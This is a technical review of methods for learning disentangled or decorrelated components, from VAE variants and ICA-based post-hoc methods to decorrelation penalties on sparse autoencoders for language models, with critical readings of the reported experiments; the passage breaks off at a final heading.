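Instead of splitting the activations of a finished network, researchers can train a network whose own coordinates serve as the components. They usually start from a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder computes a mean μⱼ(x) and a variance for each of a few scores of an image x, and draws each score zⱼ from a Gaussian with that mean and variance. The decoder then rebuilds the image from the scores. Training maximises the average over all images of

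E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures how well the decoder rebuilds the image. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the scores' distribution for this image, q(z|x), is from a fixed distribution p(z), the prior. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The prior is usually a set of independent standard Gaussians.

Higgins et al. (2017), in *Beta-VAE*, multiplied the second term by a number β greater than 1. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, explain why this favours independence. Averaged over the data, the KL term is the sum of three parts:

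I(x; z) + T(z) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

The first part is the information the scores carry about the image, the second is their total correlation, and the third measures how far each score's own distribution is from the prior. Raising β increases the penalty on total correlation, but also on information, so the reconstructions get worse.

Two later methods raise the penalty on total correlation alone. Kim and Mnih (2018) introduced FactorVAE in *Disentangling by Factorising*. It shuffles each score separately among a batch of images, much as Eichhorn and colleagues did to test ICA scores for dependence, and trains a second network to tell real sets of scores from shuffled ones. If D(z) is the second network's estimate of the probability that a set of scores z is real, the total correlation is approximately the average of log[D(z)/(1 − D(z))]. Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE estimates total correlation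 directly from each batch, without a second network.

*Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, 2017) proposes DIP-VAE, which penalises only covariance. Kim and Mnih point out that it does not constrain higher-order statistics, so it encourages decorrelation but not full independence.

| Method | Penalty added to the VAE objective | What it penalises |
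|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | (β − 1) times the whole KL term | total correlation, together with information and each score's distance from the prior |
| FactorVAE | γ T(z) | total correlation |
| β-TCVAE | (β − 1) T(z) | total correlation |
| DIP-VAE-I | λ₁ Σ Cov(μᵢ, μⱼ)² + λ₂ Σ (Var(μᵢ) − 1)² | covariance of the encoder's means |
| DIP-VAE-II | λ₁ Σ Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ)² + λ₂ Σ (Var(zᵢ) − 1)² | covariance of the sampled scores |

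Researchers call a representation disentangled when each score responds to only one source. Kim and Mnih note that low total correlation does not guarantee this. An encoder that ignores the image and draws its scores from the prior has a total correlation of zero, but its scores carry no information about the image. They also concede that their definition excludes correlated sources, and so suits synthetic data better than most realistic data.

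### Why independence is not enough for nonlinear networks

These autoencoders have a problem even when the sources are independent. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that for any set of independent continuous sources, there are infinitely many other sets of scores with exactly the same distribution in which every score depends on every source. They construct such scores in four steps:

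1. Replace each source by its rank, expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1. The result is spread evenly over that interval.
2. Convert each fraction into the value that has this rank in a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate the resulting Gaussian variables. They remain independent standard Gaussians.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1, which restores the original distributions.

For example, two sources spread evenly between 0 and 1 might have the values 0.9 and 0.5. Step 2 turns these into 1.28 and 0, a 45-degree rotation makes both 0.91, and step 4 makes both new scores 0.82. If the first source falls to 0.5 while the second stays the same, both new scores fall to 0.5. The new scores are as independent as the sources, but each one depends on both sources.

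A decoder that first reverses these steps produces exactly the same images as the original, so no amount of unlabelled data can show which scores are the true ones. Darmois's construction creates the same problem for nonlinear ICA, but Comon's theorem does not face it because it covers only linear mixtures. With the Gaussian prior of a typical VAE, step 3 alone is enough to cause the problem.

The theorem covers every possible way of generating data, but real images may have structure that favours the true sources. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) raises the possibility that some models naturally find these sources. The proof also assumes that the sources are independent, although in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, the researchers expect a similar result for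 dependent ones.

### Luck and model selection

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to see what happens in practice. They used the five methods in the table and AnnealedVAE, which gradually lets the scores carry more information during training. They ran each method on seven sets of small images, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, and measured disentanglement in six ways using the known sources.

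The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. With a good seed, a model with a poor setting often beat one that had a better setting but a bad seed. Chen and colleagues found that β-TCVAE models with lower total correlation were better disentangled, but they averaged the results for each penalty strength over 40 random starts. These averages hide the variation between single runs, which matters to someone who has only one trained model.

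Locatello and colleagues also could not pick out the good runs without labels. Neither reconstruction error nor the estimated total correlation reliably predicted disentanglement. They then tried choosing the settings that had scored best on a labelled set of images. With a new random seed, these settings did at least as well as a random choice in 80.7% of trials on the same images and 59.3% on different images. This fell to 54.9%, only slightly better than chance, when both the images and the measure of disentanglement were different.

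The penalties made the sampled scores nearly uncorrelated. But researchers normally use the encoder's means as the components, and the total correlation of the means generally rose as the penalty grew stronger. The encoder's noise can explain the difference. For example, if two means each have a variance of 0.01 and their covariance is 0.009, their correlation is 0.9. Adding independent noise with a variance of 0.99 to each mean raises the variances to one but leaves the covariance unchanged, so the correlation between the sampled scores is only 0.009. DIP-VAE-I was the exception. The total correlation of its means stayed consistently low because it penalises their covariance directly.

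### Training on correlated images

Locatello and colleagues used images generated from independent sources. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when two of the sources are correlated, in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. They first proved that correlation puts the true sources at a disadvantage.

A VAE with one score for height and another for weight has a prior that treats the two as independent, so it generates very tall people who weigh very little far more often than they occur in the data. A model whose scores stand for size and slimness can avoid this error and fit the data better. Träuble and colleagues show more generally that if the sources are dependent but a smooth, reversible transformation can turn them into variables with the prior's distribution, the model can match the data perfectly only if its scores mix the sources. The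 correct solution then fits the data worse than some wrong ones, whereas in Locatello and colleagues' theorem it fits as well as infinitely many wrong ones.

Träuble and colleagues then trained 4,260 models, 2,880 of them with the same six unsupervised methods. They scaled two sources to run from 0 to 1 and chose training images so that the difference between the two sources roughly followed a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. They set σ to 0.2, 0.4 or 0.7, which for continuous sources would give correlations of about 0.77, 0.40 and 0.16.

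In one experiment on Shapes3D, a set of images of a single object in a room, the object's size was correlated with the viewing angle. The difficulty of separating two sources using the scores was measured on a scale where higher numbers mean more mixing. For size and angle, the number rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.13 at σ = 0.7, 0.26 at σ = 0.4 and 0.38 at σ = 0.2, while the typical value for other pairs stayed at 0.08 or 0.09. The effect was much smaller on the other two sets of images. On MPI3D, which shows a robot arm, the strongest correlation raised the number only from 0.16 to 0.20.

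Weak correlation therefore did little harm, which agrees with an earlier, more optimistic test by Chen and colleagues. They trained β-TCVAE on artificial faces with two correlated pose angles, and it could still separate the angles, though less often than when they were independent. But their most common combination of angles was only four times as common as the rarest, whereas some combinations almost never occurred in Träuble and colleagues' strongest setting.

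Träuble and colleagues varied one score at a time in a strongly correlated model and found the same pattern as with size and slimness. One score changed the object's size and the viewing angle together, along the line of the correlation, and another changed them at right angles to that line. PCA would choose the same two directions for this pair. Träuble and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Rolinek and colleagues, who showed that VAEs tend towards PCA-like directions in any case.

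Träuble and colleagues give several reasons for separating correlated sources, although one could argue that size is a good concept and that a model should describe the people in its data. The correlation may change in new data, and users may want to alter one source without the other. Separate scores also matter for fairness, because a score that mixes a job skill with a protected characteristic such as sex can carry discrimination into later decisions. When the goal is to explain a finished network, the choice also depends on what its later layers use. If they respond only to size, separate components for height and weight would misdescribe the network.

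The mixed models still contained the information needed to separate the sources. One of them could accurately rebuild images whose combinations of size and angle had never appeared in training. Using labels for 100 images, Träuble and colleagues fitted a linear regression that reduced the mixing from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. Training on pairs of images that differed in only one source often separated all the sources perfectly.

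### How the DCI score works

Leemann and colleagues asked whether PCA or ICA could repair such models afterwards, without any labels. They judged the results mainly by the DCI score, which Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams introduced in 2018. The initials stand for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, but researchers often report only the first, as Leemann and colleagues do. They calculate it as follows:

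1. Train a model, such as a set of decision trees, to predict each true source from all the components' scores.
2. Record how important each component was for predicting each source.
3. For each component, rescale these importances to add up to one and calculate their entropy, using the number of sources as the base of the logarithm. Subtract the entropy from one.
4. Average the results, giving more weight to components that were more important overall.

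A component's DCI score is 1 if it helps to predict only one source and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. With six sources, a component that mixes two of them equally gets 1 − log₆2, or about 0.61. If four components each match one source and two others mix the remaining pair, the overall score is about 0.87. Small differences in DCI can therefore reflect a serious failure on the correlated pair. Other measures can miss worse failures. Kim and Mnih found a β-VAE that completely ignored the orientation of shapes but got a perfect score on the measure then in common use.

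If height and weight were correlated in a set of images, a component that perfectly captured height would also help to predict weight. Leemann and colleagues therefore trained their models on correlated images but calculated DCI on uncorrelated ones.

### PCA and ICA on trained autoencoders

The first experiment used Shapes3D, which has six sources. Leemann and colleagues correlated one pair of sources at a time at σ = 0.4, trained four kinds of autoencoder, and applied each method to the trained encoder. The three pairs were floor and background colour, orientation and background colour, and orientation and size. The table gives the average DCI over the three pairs. Its last two columns show the results for Leemann and colleagues' own methods, disjoint and independent mechanism analysis (DMA and IMA).

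| Autoencoder | Its own axes | PCA | ICA | IMA | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| FactorVAE | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

PCA made every model worse, and on DIP-VAE it reduced DCI by up to 75%. This fits PCA's reliance on differences in variance to choose its axes. DIP-VAE-I, the version tested, pushes all the means towards the same variance and zero covariance, which leaves almost no such differences.

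ICA improved β-VAE's result by 16% and 17% on two pairs and made it 7% worse on the third. It hardly changed DIP-VAE's result, and it reduced β-TCVAE's by 5% to 19% and FactorVAE's by 42% to 52%. To see how much of this is due to correlation, we can compare the results for floor and background colour at different values of σ. Each cell gives the DCI of the model's own axes, followed by that of ICA.

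| Autoencoder | Uncorrelated | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.65, 0.67 | 0.50, 0.57 | 0.67, 0.39 |
| FactorVAE | 0.65, 0.39 | 0.51, 0.29 | 0.44, 0.19 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.50, 0.64 | 0.62, 0.54 | 0.58, 0.52 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.87, 0.87 | 0.63, 0.63 | 0.69, 0.67 |

Without correlation, ICA matched or improved on the original axes in three of the four models. With strong correlation, it did not improve any of them. But ICA made FactorVAE's axes worse even when all the sources were independent, so correlation cannot be the only cause of its failures. One possible reason is that VAE training pushes the scores towards a Gaussian distribution. The models' own axes also did not get steadily worse as the correlation rose. Leemann and colleagues chose the penalty strength separately for each setting and averaged over only five seeds, so some of these differences may be noise.

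### ICA on a classifier

The results for a classifier were clearer. Leemann and colleagues trained a network to sort Shapes3D images into eight classes, defined by four properties with two values each, such as cube or cylinder. The network's six-dimensional activations formed clusters, so their distribution was far from Gaussian. The researchers then tested how well each method recovered the four properties.

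| Axes | Uncorrelated | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.15 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.244 | 0.238 |
| PCA | 0.343 | 0.373 | 0.376 | 0.238 |
| ICA | 0.652 | 0.311 | 0.309 | 0.409 |
| IMA | 0.266 | 0.333 | 0.302 | 0.295 |
| DMA | 0.369 | 0.392 | 0.411 | 0.435 |

ICA far outperformed every other method when the sources were uncorrelated, but correlating two of them cut its DCI by more than half. Its DCI partly recovered at σ = 0.1. Leemann and colleagues suggest that two nearly identical sources behave like a single source, which brings the problem closer to the easier case of three independent sources.

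DMA did best on the correlated data, but at σ = 0.2 and 0.15 its lead over PCA was about the size of the standard errors. Its best result, 0.435, was also well below ICA's 0.652, so on this classifier DMA did not make up for the performance ICA lost.

### Using gradients instead of scores

DMA and IMA use the encoder's gradients, not the distribution of the scores. These gradients measure how much each score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Even if tall people are usually heavy, the part of an image that shows height may differ from the part that shows weight.

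Suppose an image has two pixels. The brightness of a wall, a, sets the first, and the brightness of a floor, b, sets the second. An encoder computes e₁ = a + b, whose gradient with respect to the pixels is (1, 1), and e₂ = b, whose gradient is (0, 1). Subtracting e₂ from e₁ gives a, whose gradient is (1, 0). Apart from order and scale, a and b are the only combinations of e₁ and e₂ for which no pixel affects both scores. This calculation doesn't depend on how often bright walls and bright floors occur together.

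DMA generalises this idea. When each source affects a different set of pixels in any given image, any invertible linear transformation of the activations recovers the sources, up to order and scale, if its scores have non-overlapping gradients. The affected pixels may differ from image to image, as when an object moves. The sources can have any distribution, including a correlated Gaussian one.

IMA requires only that the sources' effects on the image be at right angles, so two sources may affect the same pixels. Luigi Gresele and colleagues introduced this condition in 2021, and its name refers to the sources' effects, not to statistical independence. In the two-pixel example, the gradients of a and b are at right angles, but so are those of a + b and a − b, which are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Telling the two pairs apart therefore requires images in which the relative strength of the sources'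 effects differs. Suppose that in a second image, the same change in a alters the first pixel twice as much. The gradients of a + b and a − b are then (1/2, 1) and (1/2, −1), which are not at right angles, so only a and b meet the condition in both images. The algebra is the same as for recovering uncorrelated sources from two covariance matrices, with images in place of domains.

Both theorems also require that the encoder's activations be an invertible linear function of the sources, and that the encoder not respond to changes in the image that no source could cause. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that real images and encoders seldom meet these conditions exactly, and their algorithms only search for the transformation that comes closest. They recommend DMA mainly for images. It would be harder to justify for text, where the same words can reveal a passage's language, subject and tone.

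### Gains and failures

Leemann and colleagues first tested the theorems on two artificial sets of images. In the first, three bars changed in brightness and a fourth moved up and down. The theory predicts that DMA will work here because the bars never overlapped, and that IMA will fail because the relative strength of their effects never changed. The second set contained a single bar that changed in colour, width and position. These three sources affected the same pixels, so DMA should fail, while IMA should work. Both predictions were correct, and the successful method recovered the sources perfectly each time.

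On the correlated Shapes3D images, DMA gave the best result in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and source pair, with gains of up to 29% over the model's own axes. The gains were larger when the researchers scored only the correlated pair. For floor and background colour in β-VAE, DMA raised DCI from 0.58 to 0.87. In a separate test with Gaussian sources, which ICA is not guaranteed to separate, DMA and IMA scored on average 0.145 higher than β-VAE's own axes for correlations up to 0.85. At higher correlations, the advantage disappeared, possibly because the encoder had merged the two sources into one.

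The exception among the 12 combinations was FactorVAE with correlated orientation and size, where DMA reduced DCI from 0.71 to 0.56. The methods also did poorly on photographs from MPI3D. DMA and IMA improved some models slightly, but β-TCVAE's own axes were better than those found by either method for all three pairs tested. Leemann and colleagues point out that the autoencoder they inspected rebuilt the robot arm only as a blur, so its encoder may not have stored the information the methods were supposed to separate.

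### Birds

The last test used a network trained on images from a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Leemann and colleagues extracted 30 components from its 512-dimensional activations. Since the true sources are unknown, they compared the components with 312 attributes that people had recorded for each species, such as wing colour or beak shape. They split each component's scores into positive and negative halves, averaged each half by species, and matched it with the attribute that had the highest rank correlation.

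One DMA component had white birds at one end and black birds at the other. Across 30 components, the average correlation with the best-matching attribute was 0.56 for DMA, 0.54 for IMA, 0.44 for PCA and 0.39 for ICA. ConceptSHAP and ACE, two other methods designed to find concepts in image networks, averaged 0.55 and 0.53. PCA's best component had a higher correlation than DMA's (0.79 versus 0.70), but PCA's other components were much weaker.

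These correlations look higher than they should because each is the best of 312. Leemann and colleagues found that PCA and ICA were not much better than random directions. DMA did substantially better than PCA and ICA, but its lead over ConceptSHAP was only slightly larger than the spread between runs.

ICA's poor result is also weak evidence about the effect of correlation. In the test with one hidden direction, d² samples were too few for FastICA, and the whole bird collection has less than a twentieth of that number, so ICA might have failed even if the birds' attributes had been independent.

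## Do decorrelation penalties make sparse autoencoder features more distinct?

Correlated concepts can distort an SAE, as they can an image model, even though an SAE can return components with correlated scores. If the SAE has too few components, or can activate too few of them at once, it can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing correlated sources. Researchers have added penalties to the training loss to make the components more distinct. Some penalties apply to the components' directions and others to their scores, and the two kinds have different effects.

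### Too few components

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) demonstrated the problem in *Feature Hedging* with an SAE that had only one component for two sources. The sources had perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂, and each was either off (0) or on (1). The first source was on for 25% of inputs, and the component learned to track it.

We can work out how much of the second source the component should pick up. Suppose its score is one when the first source is on and zero otherwise. The squared error is smallest when the SAE's learned offset equals the average activation with the component off, and the component's direction adds the difference between that and the average with it on. If the second source is on for a fraction q₁ of the inputs where the first is on, and a fraction q₀ of the rest, the direction is

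d₁ + (q₁ − q₀)d₂

The coefficient q₁ − q₀ equals the covariance of the two sources divided by the variance of the first. It is zero when the sources are uncorrelated and otherwise has the same sign as their correlation. The experimental results followed this pattern.

| Relation between the sources | q₁ | q₀ | What the component contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | the first source only |
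| Second occurs only with the first | 0.2 | 0 | also a positive share of the second |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | also a positive share, unless the sparsity penalty was strong |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | also a negative share |

In the second row, the component's cosine with d₂ was about a quarter of its cosine with d₁, close to the 0.2 that the formula predicts. Chanin and colleagues call this mixing "feature hedging". A stronger sparsity penalty prevented it only in the third row. There, a component that contains some of the second source also activates when that source occurs alone, which increases the penalty. SAEs with two components recovered both sources even when they were positively or negatively correlated, so correlation caused mixing only when there were too few components.

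To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues continued training a trained SAE both with and without 64 added components. If the old components had contained parts of the new ones, their directions should shift along the new directions as those parts move out. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with 128 to 65,536 components, this shift was always larger than the shift along random directions, and it was by far the largest in SAEs with 4,096 components or fewer. However, random directions are a lenient baseline, because trained directions tend to lie where the activations vary most, and any other change in the SAE would tend to lie there too.

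In an example that is easier to interpret, a component added to an SAE with 8,192 others responded to links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old component that lost the most along the new direction responded to "rel", the HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

Wider SAEs have less hedging but more feature absorption, in which a specific component replaces a general one on some inputs. For example, a component for US cities might stay inactive on New York and Detroit because each has its own component. The sparsity penalty encourages this because one active component incurs a smaller penalty than two. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by training nested subsets of components to each reconstruct the activations independently. But Chanin and colleagues found that this design makes hedging worse, because the smallest subsets are effectively narrow SAEs.

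### Too few active components

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, gave an SAE enough components but limited how many could be active. Their first model had five sources with perpendicular directions. Each source was on for 40% of inputs, so on average two were on at once. One source had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another.

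An SAE that could activate two components on average recovered all five sources. The researchers then lowered the average to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution. The components for the other four sources each came to include a positive share of the shared source, but no share of one another. The share was negative when the correlations were −0.4, and no mixing occurred without correlation. When the average was below 1.7, the components hardly resembled the sources.

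In a larger model with 50 sources, an average of 11 were active at a time. An SAE limited to five active components had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the 50 correct directions and the same limit had an error of 4.88. Training therefore favours the wrong directions when the limit is too low. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which here would lead them to reject the correct SAE.

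A limit of 18 was also harmful, but many components remained correct, while a limit of five affected all of them. Training still found the sources when the limit started at 20 and ended at 11, but did not fully recover when it started at two and rose to 11.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that a limit that is too low causes mixing, but their theorem does not completely fit the experiments. It covers inputs where component i is active and source j is present but left out. Adding a little of source j to component i then reduces the error at a rate proportional to the average product of the two sources' strengths on those inputs. Strengths are never negative, so this average can't be negative, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that correlation determines its sign. The theorem therefore predicts positive mixing even for independent or negatively correlated sources.

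This is probably because the SAE in the theorem has no learned offset. With an offset, the SAE can always add a missing source's average contribution. Only deviations from that average can then mix in, and these depend on the correlation, as in the calculation for one component.

### Choosing the sparsity by the overlap between directions

In a real language model, nobody knows how many sources are active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest training SAEs at several sparsity levels and comparing the average overlap between their directions,

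c = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs i ≠ j

Components that each contain part of the same source overlap more, so c should be lowest near the right level. In the model with 50 sources, c was lowest at the true value of 11.

The results for language models were less precise. The curve had a clear minimum for Llama 3.2 1B but was nearly flat over a wide range for layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B. In both models, c rose sharply once the average number of active components fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks also peaked around this point. If this analysis is right, most public SAEs are too sparse, since they activate fewer than 100 components. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend c mainly to rule out using too few active components.

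Even for that purpose, c can miss a lot of mixing. Two components that each have a cosine of 0.1 with the same extra source gain an overlap of only 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions already have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017. If every component had a cosine of 0.1 with one shared source, that average would rise only to about 0.018. Using c this way also assumes that the sources' directions are close to perpendicular. It is not a fair way to choose the sparsity of an SAE trained to have little overlap, because that training lowers c directly.

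### Directions and scores

The simplest penalty on directions adds up the squared inner products of all pairs, Σ (dᵢ · dⱼ)². The corresponding penalty on scores adds up their squared correlations, Σ corr(fᵢ, fⱼ)². If each pair is counted in both orders, these sums equal the squared distance between a matrix and the identity, ‖DᵀD − I‖² for directions of length one and ‖Corr(f) − I‖² for scores.

In the model with five sources, the correct directions are perpendicular, so the penalty on directions is zero at the correct solution. But the scores have four correlations of 0.4, each counted twice, so the penalty on scores is 8 × 0.4², or 1.28. This penalty would push the SAE away from the correct solution even at the right sparsity level.

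Penalties on scores also miss a common kind of duplication. Suppose a concept occurs on 2% of tokens, and two components with the same meaning each represent it on a different half of those tokens. Their correlation is only about −0.01, so the penalty barely affects them. The penalty would be large only if both components were active on the same tokens. A penalty on directions would detect duplicates in either case, as long as their directions were similar.

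The directions of an SAE with more components than dimensions cannot all be perpendicular. By a bound that Welch proved in 1974, the average squared cosine between 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions is at least 0.00042. Random directions average 0.00043, so a penalty can usefully reduce only overlap that is well above the random level.

### Edits that stay local

*Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) penalised overlap between directions to make edits more precise. If a later layer reads component j by taking the inner product with its direction dⱼ, increasing component i's score by δ changes that reading by δ(dᵢ · dⱼ). The change is half of δ when the directions are 60 degrees apart and zero when they are perpendicular.

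They started from a trained SAE with 65,536 components, 20 of them active at a time, and fine-tuned it on maths problems. The loss was the relative reconstruction error plus

λ Σ (dᵢ · dⱼ)², summed over the pairs i < j

To save computation, they calculated the penalty on 1,024 randomly chosen directions at each step. They then froze the SAE's directions, inserted the SAE after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and fine-tuned the language model around it. They did this for three penalty strengths and for no penalty (λ = 0).

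To test the edits, they found 12 components for men's first names and swapped each one for each of the others in 30 maths problems, making 3,960 replacements. The new name appeared in 74.9% of the answers with the strongest penalty, compared with 62.2% without one. Maths accuracy did not change significantly. In one case, they replaced the component for *Mike* with one that responded to aquariums, and the model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the right answer.

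The effect on the rest of the text was much smaller. With the strongest penalty, 77.3% of the original answer's tokens reappeared in the same order after the edit, compared with 76.3% without a penalty. The two weaker penalties made this measure worse, at 74.6% and 73.0%. Miller and colleagues trained only one SAE for each strength, so their error bars reflect the choice of test examples, not variation between training runs.

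The penalty did not make the components easier to describe. When a language model tried to match each component's description to one of five passages, it was right 37% to 47% of the time, with no significant difference between penalty strengths. The components that Miller and colleagues examined also kept their meanings. The component for a given name was the same dictionary entry at every strength. They take this as a sign that the penalty changed the geometry but not the concepts. This stability is useful for editing, but it suggests that the penalty separated concepts that were already distinct and did not reveal new ones. The method also modifies the language model, so the components may not explain the original model.

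### Penalising only the nearest neighbours

OrtSAE, which Korznikov and colleagues introduced in 2025, penalises directions without changing the language model. It compares each direction with its most similar neighbour and penalises their cosine. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, added weights based on the scores. Their penalty for n components is

(1/n) Σᵢ ρᵢ² (‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

where j is the nearest neighbour of i, ρᵢ is the cosine between them (or zero if it is negative), and ‖zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of component i's squared scores over a batch.

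Penalising the sum of the components' norms favours merging similar components. Suppose two components have the same direction, and each has a score of one on a different set of 100 inputs. Each component's scores have a norm of √100 = 10, so the two norms add up to 20. A single component covering all 200 inputs has a norm of √200, or about 14. The usual sparsity penalty, on the sum of the scores, is 200 in both cases.

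Jin and colleagues' method penalises components with similar directions, using weights that depend only on the size of each component's scores. The penalty is the same whether two components are active on the same inputs or on different ones, so it doesn't decorrelate the scores. This differs from the paper's description of the method as penalising similar components that are active together.

The researchers trained SAEs with 65,536 components on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 60 to 120 active at a time, and compared five designs. C2R had less absorption than OrtSAE or the same SAE without a penalty. It also had less feature splitting, in which a general component such as "Mathematics" splits into narrower ones such as "Algebra" and "Geometry". Matryoshka SAEs had even less of both, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately. C2R did not reduce reconstruction quality at the chosen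 penalty strength, but it began to when the researchers doubled that strength.

C2R also had the lowest average cosine between each direction and its nearest neighbour, slightly below OrtSAE's. This is weak evidence of distinct components because both methods minimise a closely related quantity during training. The results on absorption are more informative because neither penalty measures it directly. As in the experiments with maths problems, the components were about as easy to describe with the penalty as without it.

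Jin and colleagues prove that their penalty discourages feature splitting and absorption under a condition that held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorbed pairs they checked. They acknowledge that it may also suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar. Neither the proof nor the benchmark scores can show how often this happens, because nobody has a list of the features the model uses.

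### Penalising correlated scores

Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, penalised correlations between scores. His network has an encoder but no decoder, so it doesn't try to reconstruct its input. It calculates a number aⱼ for each component with one linear layer followed by ReLU, and minimises

−log Σ exp(−aⱼ) − Σ log Var(aⱼ) + ‖Corr(a) − I‖²

averaging the first term over the inputs. That term requires at least one component to match each input closely, and a low aⱼ means a close match. The second prevents any component from giving the same output for every input. The third penalises correlation.

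Oursland tested this on images of handwritten digits, using 64 components and different parts of the loss. A component counted as dead if its output barely varied.

| Terms in the loss | Dead components | Squared distance of the correlation matrix from the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Matching only | 64 | not reported |
| Matching and variance | 0 | 1,875 |
| Matching, variance and decorrelation | 0 | 29 |
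| Variance and decorrelation | 0 | 28 |

There are 64 × 63 off-diagonal correlations, so 1,875 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.68, and 29 to about 0.08. The penalty reduced the correlations, as intended, but the last column measures exactly the quantity that the penalty minimises.

A simple classifier correctly identified 93.4% of digits from the full model's outputs, compared with 90.3% from those of an SAE that also had 64 components. The full model, which has no decoder, had half as many parameters and activated 27% of its components per image, compared with 50% for the SAE. However, when Oursland used the encoder's transposed weights as a substitute decoder, the full model's reconstruction error was 0.143, compared with 0.026 for the SAE.

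The SAE was a weak baseline, because a similar classifier using the raw pixels gets about 92%. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of decorrelation, since the two models differ in their whole training objective and Oursland did not report the classifier's accuracy for each row of the table.

The components looked like whole digits, and each digit had several, such as upright and slanted versions, even though the scores were decorrelated. We could call these components distinct, because a slanted 1 differs from an upright 1, or redundant, because both represent the same digit. We can't tell from the correlation matrix which description is better.

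Scaling up would also be difficult. An SAE with 65,536 components has more than two billion pairs of scores. If two independent components are each active on one token in 1,000, they are both active on only one token in a million, so a normal training batch contains almost no evidence about their correlation. Oursland's test had 2,016 pairs, and the average component was active on more than a quarter of the images.

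### Measuring whether meanings differ

To test whether components differ in meaning, researchers need a measure that isn't part of the training loss. One option is to have a language model describe each component, convert the descriptions into embeddings and calculate the average distance between them. The result depends heavily on how the descriptions are written. When Miller and colleagues had a model label components from maths problems, they told it to name the most specific shared word and forbade labels such as "mathematical". Broader labels would bring the embeddings closer together even if the components stayed the same. Descriptions of the names *Mike* and *John* might also be nearly identical, although the editing experiment depended on telling such names apart.

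Another option is to compare the tokens on which components are active. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, did this for components of weight matrices, each of which reads information along one direction and writes it along another. If T₁ and T₂ are the sets of different tokens on which two components are active, the overlap is

|T₁ ∩ T₂| / |T₁ ∪ T₂|

If one component is active on *car*, *truck* and *bus* and another is active on *bus*, *train* and *tram*, they share one of five tokens, so their overlap is 0.2. This measure doesn't need descriptions, but it ignores context. Components for river banks and financial banks could both be active on *bank* and nothing else, which would give them an overlap of 1. Components for *car* and *automobile* could have an overlap of 0.

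Cao and colleagues used this measure alongside the intruder test, with short passages of text. They compared their method, ASPD, with an earlier one called VPD and with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input. Each cell gives the intruder score, followed by the average overlap. Guessing would give an intruder score of 0.2.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
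|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68, 0.01 | 0.62, 0.03 | 0.57, 0.03 |
| Transcoder | 0.54, 0.00 | 0.29, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.05 |
| VPD | 0.37, 0.01 | 0.20, 0.44 | 0.22, 0.18 |

In GPT-2, each of the three methods produced components with almost no overlap, but the methods' intruder scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.68. Components can therefore be active on different tokens without being easy to recognise. Cao and colleagues measure diversity separately because, they argue, a method could score well on the intruder test even if all its components meant the same thing. Their table contains no such case, since the methods with the most overlap were also the hardest to interpret.

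The intruder test would reveal if all the components meant the same thing, because the intruder would look like the other passages and the judge could only guess. But the test can miss partial duplication, as with word embeddings. If 1,000 components covered only 20 themes, with 50 identical components for each, a perfect judge would still score about 0.96.

The average overlap would not reveal the duplicates either. If different themes shared no tokens, the average would be about 0.05, similar to the best values for Gemma and Qwen. A low average therefore can't rule out duplicates among ASPD's components, though this example doesn't show that there are any. Reporting each component's overlap with its closest match would reveal such duplicates, because that overlap would be 1 for every component in the example.

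### When overlap is correct

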